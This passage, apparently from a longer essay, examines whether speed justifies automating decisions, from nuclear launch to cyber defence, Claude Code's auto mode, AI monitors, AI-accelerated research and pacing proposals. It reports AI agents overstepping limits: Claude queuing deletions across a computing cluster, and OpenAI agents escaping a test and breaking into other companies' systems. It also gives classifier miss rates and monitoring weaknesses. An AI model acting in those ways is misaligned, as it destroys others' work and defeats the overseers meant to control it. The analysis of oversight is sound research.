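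In *Whither Skynet*, O'Brien (2019) argued that leaders' time to respond to an attack was not shrinking much. Russia's hypersonic glider is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning. Russia's nuclear torpedo can threaten ports, but not the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Command, which directs US nuclear forces. Submarine-launched cruise missiles are a real danger to Washington, but they have been for decades. O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with a real crisis, in which an enemy feeds sensors false data and then destroys them.

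O'Brien suggested ways to gain time instead. The president's aircraft could refuel in the air and stay up for hours longer, and submarine captains could carry sealed orders in case the government was destroyed. CSIS published a more sympathetic reply to Lowther and McGiffin, which accepted that they might be right about the shortage of time and rejected only their remedy.

Michael Horowitz, whom Field interviewed, objected that engineers would have to train the system entirely on simulations, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. He also thought the United States didn't need the system, because a country that can always retaliate can tolerate some variation in how fast it responds. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means there has already been a first. This is a fair point about the danger of waiting, but launching sooner would not stop the warheads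 already on their way.

### Commitments by December 2026

Several governments have since promised to keep people in control, but none of the promises is an enforceable ban.

| Commitment | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Paper by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | A statement of policy |
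| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | People, not AI, control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not binding |
| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision takes positive human action | A statement of policy in law, with no penalty |
| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | Human control over nuclear command systems that use AI | Not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it |

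In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, written after he retired, Shanahan (2025) calls the agreement between Biden and Xi an important beginning but notes that later administrations may not follow through on it. He also points out that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI contained a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that AI would speed up decisions but remain subordinate to human authority.

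In Section 224, Congress requires a human decision to fire some defensive weapons at a rising missile, but in the 2024 act it only states a policy on launching nuclear missiles. In late 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in general, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but the resolution is not about nuclear launch.

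North Korea has gone furthest toward automating the decision to launch. A law it passed in 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would order the strike.

### Stakes, submarines and political control

The extreme stakes offer one explanation for these limits. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is real, *G* the gain from responding in time to a real attack, and *L* the loss from responding to a false one. An automatic response makes sense only if

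***p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.**

If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 100 times worse than losing the silo missiles, launching is justified only when *p*, the probability that the attack is real, is above 99%. Of the thousands of readings that officers assessed in 1979 and 1980, none was an attack. The threshold is lower for a ship's gun, because firing at nothing wastes some ammunition, while failing to fire at a real missile may sink the ship.

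Submarines reduce *G*, because a president who knows the submarines will survive gains little by launching the silo missiles early. The American timeline fits this explanation. The first American submarine with nuclear ballistic missiles went on patrol in 1960, and presidents tightened control over nuclear weapons in 1962 and 1968. The stakes were already enormous in 1956, so they alone don't explain the change. North Korea, which has no submarine force it can rely on, wrote an automatic strike into law. But the United States adopted launch on warning when it already had many missile submarines, so the submarines didn't remove the pressure to act fast.

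A third explanation is that leaders don't like to give up power over war. This accounts well for the locks, which restrained American officers as much as anyone. Wills and Scarry describe how much authority presidents gained because there were only a few minutes to decide, and a president who let a machine decide would lose some of that authority. But leaders can also see an automatic response as a way to keep control after they die, which is roughly what Perimeter provided.

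Submarines seem to be the main reason the United States was able to wait before launching, and it seems to have wanted to wait mainly because the stakes were so high. This case counts against the view that accepting the speed argument for automating one decision leads to accepting it for others. Lowther and McGiffin themselves recall that the United States automated much of its early air defence with a computer system called SAGE but was reluctant to let computers make launch decisions.

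The rule that a person must decide whether to launch also nearly passes the test for a limit that held. Judging by the Soviet Perimeter system, automatic retaliation was technically possible by the 1980s. Shorter missile flight times put pressure on the rule by leaving people less time to decide, yet no government is known to have let a machine order a launch. The main reason for doubt is that governments keep their launch systems secret.

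The limit on automating launch decisions could weaken if it depends mainly on submarines. Shanahan warns that AI may learn to find submarines at sea, which would make governments less sure that they could retaliate and give them more reason to strike first. Leaders would still keep the decision if the stakes or political control matter more.

### When machines shape the warning and the options

Shanahan considers it easy to forbid giving a machine launch authority, and now worries more about the information that reaches the president. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary intelligence systems feed into them. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, and the summary might influence an assessment that shapes a president's options, without anyone who later relies on it knowing that AI was involved. Rautenbach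 (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, also fears that AI could raise the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning", though he thinks it might reduce human error and bias.

People tend to believe automated systems. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they remembered supporting evidence that did not exist. Horowitz worries that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that there won't be a Petrov at all.

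This objection is serious, but it doesn't show that people lack real control whenever they base a decision on a machine's warning. Computers produced the false warnings in 1979 and 1980, and officers could reject them because they could telephone the radar stations. They would have had no real control if they could have checked only the faulty screen. Software that merges all the sensor data into a single assessment could take away that second source, even if the president still gives the order.

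AI could also make the decision more meaningful. O'Brien recalls that in 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads, and others of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect them until January 1963, months after American leaders had planned to bomb and invade the island. Software that matched the photographs in time would have given the president vital information and left him days to think about it.

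Researchers could test how much of a formality the human decision is by giving experienced officers false warnings in a simulated crisis. Half would see the separate sensor readings, and the other half would see only an AI system's summary. If the officers who saw only the summary almost never rejected a false warning, while the others often did, governments would need to protect the person's access to independent evidence as well as keep a person in charge of the launch. Records of real exercises would also help if they showed how often the people playing the president chose something other than the recommended option, and how many minutes they took.

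## Are speed arguments widening what AI systems may do alone?

In 1980, American officers had minutes to check a warning of nuclear attack and used that time to find out that it was false. Programmers can usually take as long as they like to check what an AI agent proposes, but they nearly always approve it at once. AI companies now cite speed as a reason to stop asking them. Companies also cite speed in defending networks against hackers, monitoring other AI systems and doing AI research. Whether the speed argument applies depends on the consequences of waiting. People may be too slow if waiting would let an attacker in, but if it would only mean that less work gets done, the company's reason for automating is that it wants more output.

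### Defence against cyberattack

Security companies have the strongest argument from speed, because attackers determine how quickly defenders must respond. CrowdStrike, an American security company, measures how long intruders take to move from the first computer they break into to others on the same network. Its 2026 threat report gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, and 27 seconds for the fastest. An analyst on duty might respond within 29 minutes, but not 27 seconds. AI is also making attackers faster. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did 80 to 90% of the work and often made several requests a second.

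Microsoft's security software can disable a user's account or disconnect a computer from the network without waiting for approval. An administrator can usually restore a wrongly disabled account in the morning, so letting the software act in time is probably better than waiting for a person who would act too late.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million of its customers' computers. The company distributed such updates quickly to keep up with new attacks. It withdrew this one after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers had to be repaired by hand. CrowdStrike then began to release updates in stages and gave customers, who had time to decide, more control over when to install them.

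Repairing the flaw that let an intruder in is usually less urgent than isolating the affected computers. A company can often test a repair for days before installing it, although attackers who use AI to find flaws may shorten that time. In a contest run by the US research agency DARPA that ended in 2025, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. If a company lets the software that isolates computers also install untested repairs, it needs to show that the repairs are just as urgent.

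### Coding agents that ask less often

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode the agent can read files and edit the user's project without any check. An automated classifier reviews riskier actions, such as commands to the operating system, and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

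In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) gives Anthropic's speed argument, which is that human review of every command "becomes the bottleneck" when sessions last for hours or several run at once. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes a related problem, that users can't start a large task and walk away. Neither problem is a deadline in the sense of the inequality. If a command waits until the programmer returns from lunch, the task finishes an hour later and usually nothing worse happens.

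Anthropic's better argument is that people were approving commands without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

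| | People approving each action | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands caught in the experiment | 13.6% | 89% |
| The same, after 50 or more earlier requests | About 5% | About the same as before |
| Real sessions with serious harm the user had not asked for, among those flagged for review | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and people blocked only 6 that it had allowed, so requiring both checks would have caught 943.

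The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with access to her employer's database. The last row of the table is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep them safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to anything they could badly damage.

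Running more commands can also cancel the gain in safety. People missed about 86% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%, roughly an eighth as many. If auto mode leads someone to run eight times as many commands, and the same share of them are dangerous, about the same number of dangerous commands get through as before.

Users judge more carefully when the question is worth their time. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of requests to run a single action. Approving a plan authorises work in advance, and these figures give no evidence that people are too slow to do it.

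Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which predates the change of default, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that these users have moved from approving to monitoring, and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action. The figures fit that account, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

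Having a human on the loop works only if that person notices mistakes in time. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen that long. Somewhat reassuringly, only 0.8% of the actions the study sampled from Anthropic's business customers appeared to be irreversible.

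### AI systems that monitor AI systems

The classifier in auto mode is one AI system supervising another. AI companies make a similar argument for monitoring the agents they use internally, which take more actions than employees can read. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected live use, but METR has not verified this.

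Speed is a good reason to let a monitor stop an agent. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A person who noticed a minute later might have been too late to prevent the damage. A monitor that can stop the agent immediately, like a protective relay, limits the damage and gives people time to work out what went wrong.

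Speed is a much weaker reason to let the monitor approve actions, because an agent can normally wait for an answer. Anthropic's tests of an early version show that the company weighed safety against interruptions. A fast first filter missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and stopped 8.5% of harmless ones. A second, more careful check reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through to 17%.

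Anthropic could have sent the user everything that the first filter stopped, which would have included about one in twelve harmless actions. Its decision not to is defensible, because she might soon have approved those without reading them too. But what she lacked was attention rather than time, and Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

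### The pace of AI research

AI companies also use agents to build better AI. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much difference this makes. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

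The public part of the estimate rests on a combined benchmark score, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

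Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

**progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.**

If AI doubles the labour, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If the company also doubles the computing power for experiments to test the extra ideas, progress becomes twice as fast. Part of that speedup comes from the added chips, although the company bought them because of AI.

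Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher achieves, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Kwa also mentions that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did, a small example of giving an AI system a task that could have waited.

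People still make the most important research decisions. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training by itself, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. AI already does some less important work unattended. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, agents run experiments overnight to improve test scores, and engineers review the resulting code in the morning.

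The deadline in AI research comes mostly from rivals. A company that waits three months may lose its lead, but the companies can move a deadline they set for one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into two other companies' systems. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

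Faster research also leaves people less time to judge its results. If models improve twice as fast, they advance as much during a three-month safety review as they used to in six months. The company then has a speed argument for automating the review. The example of the four dams illustrated this upward spread.

Outside oversight is already lagging. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while privately it estimated a factor just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

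### One agent for fast and slow decisions

A ship's anti-missile gun or a protective relay can't make slower decisions, such as awarding benefits or choosing shares. Automating those decisions meant buying or building something else, which gave people a chance to object. A general AI agent isn't physically limited in this way. Anthropic's study of autonomy found agents fixing software, trading cryptocurrency, retrieving patients' records and responding to fire emergencies, though some of these may have been simulations. Software made up nearly half of the activity.

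Suppose the dam's owner gives an agent control of the gates so that it can respond to flash floods. The same agent may already answer the owner's email and draft the schedule for the spring releases. The owner could let it carry out that schedule by changing its settings, without adding motors or wiring. If its permission is to "operate the gates", even the settings may not need to change. Listing the permitted uses of such a system in advance is also hard, as the Pentagon argued in its dispute with Anthropic.

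Auto mode has already spread in this way. In late October 2026 Anthropic began making it the default in most Claude apps, although its safety figures cover only Claude Code. The spread is easy to trace because Anthropic extended the same feature under the same name. Many of the newly covered actions can wait for approval. But the introduction of auto mode doesn't meet the first condition for creep, because convenience explains both the introduction and the later extension. Anthropic introduced auto mode to save users from interruptions and careless approvals, not because programmers were too slow to prevent harm.

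Software permissions can also be much narrower than those built into hardware. The dam's owner could let the agent open one gate, only while a gauge shows a flood, and have the permission expire at midnight. Auto mode has rules of this kind, including some actions that the classifier should never approve. A general agent makes both broad and precise permissions easy to grant, and organisations will probably choose whichever saves them more trouble.

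### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend the competition view from armies to whole societies. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI does people's work better or more cheaply, a company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

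These losses can reinforce each other. People who no longer earn wages have less money and political influence, so they find it harder to win laws that protect their remaining role. AI systems can displace people by being cheaper or better as well as faster. The argument therefore doesn't depend on automation justified by speed spreading to decisions that people have time to make, and limiting speed arguments would not resolve the concern.

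Critics reply that delegating a decision is different from losing control of it. A company owner who leaves daily decisions to a manager can still dismiss that manager. If AI systems reliably do what people want, citizens could use them to notice a loss of influence and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to preserve people's influence, because an AI system can serve its user faithfully while institutions stop depending on most people.

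The two-pilot rule in aviation also counts against the idea that competition always removes human decisions. The rule binds every airline, so no airline can gain an advantage by flying with one pilot. The idea is more convincing where no regulator covers all the competitors, as with armies and AI companies in different countries.

### Slowing the fast process instead

If AI research is moving too fast for people to supervise, they can automate the supervision or slow the research. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included senior executives. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures,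 according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further that September and called for slower progress now. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI fails. Amodei argues that today's models do fail in instructive ways, so researchers could use an extra year or two to make later ones safer. Market circuit breakers similarly pause trading to give people time to respond.

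In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements, including outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has decided to delay its next training run.

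A fixed wait slows research more as research gets faster. If a company can't start on the next model until the wait is over,

**models per year = 365 ÷ (days to build a model + days of waiting).**

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 18 | 11 | 3.8 |

With a 90-day wait, no company could complete more than about four rounds a year, however fast its AI worked. In practice the effect would be smaller, because employees would keep using the older model. The law would also have to define what counts as a "much stronger" model and what counts as helping to build one.

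Government access to models before release is a weaker restraint. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, which gives officials time to look for dangers to the public. But a company can use an unreleased model for its own research in the meantime, so this access needn't slow the process that METR measured.

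Critics also object to who is making the proposal. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but thinks that the industry shouldn't set its own pace, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning. Both have a point. Testing and reporting cost a small rival proportionally more than they cost Anthropic, though the wait itself would first affect whoever has the strongest model. The objection matters for deciding who should write the rules, but it doesn't settle whether a wait would make AI safer.

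The more serious difficulty is that a company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't, at home or in China. Amodei answers that evaluators with an employee's access could verify that companies keep their commitments. This is more promising than inspecting autonomous weapons, because a software update can completely change how a weapon behaves. But METR's experience shows the limits of access that depends on the company's consent. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

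### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and the safe operation of power and water supplies. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The act also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

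The act requires human oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a person doesn't generally have to approve each decision. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if the requirement would be disproportionate.

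These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the data protection regulation, which covers decisions made solely by machine, still applies.

The EU AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems will cover little of the automation that companies now justify by speed. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count as high-risk safety components. A coding agent isn't high-risk unless someone intends it for a use the act lists, and the act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. From December 2027, a bank that uses an AI agent to assess people's creditworthiness will need a trained person who can overrule it, but an AI company that lets the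 same agent run experiments overnight won't need one.
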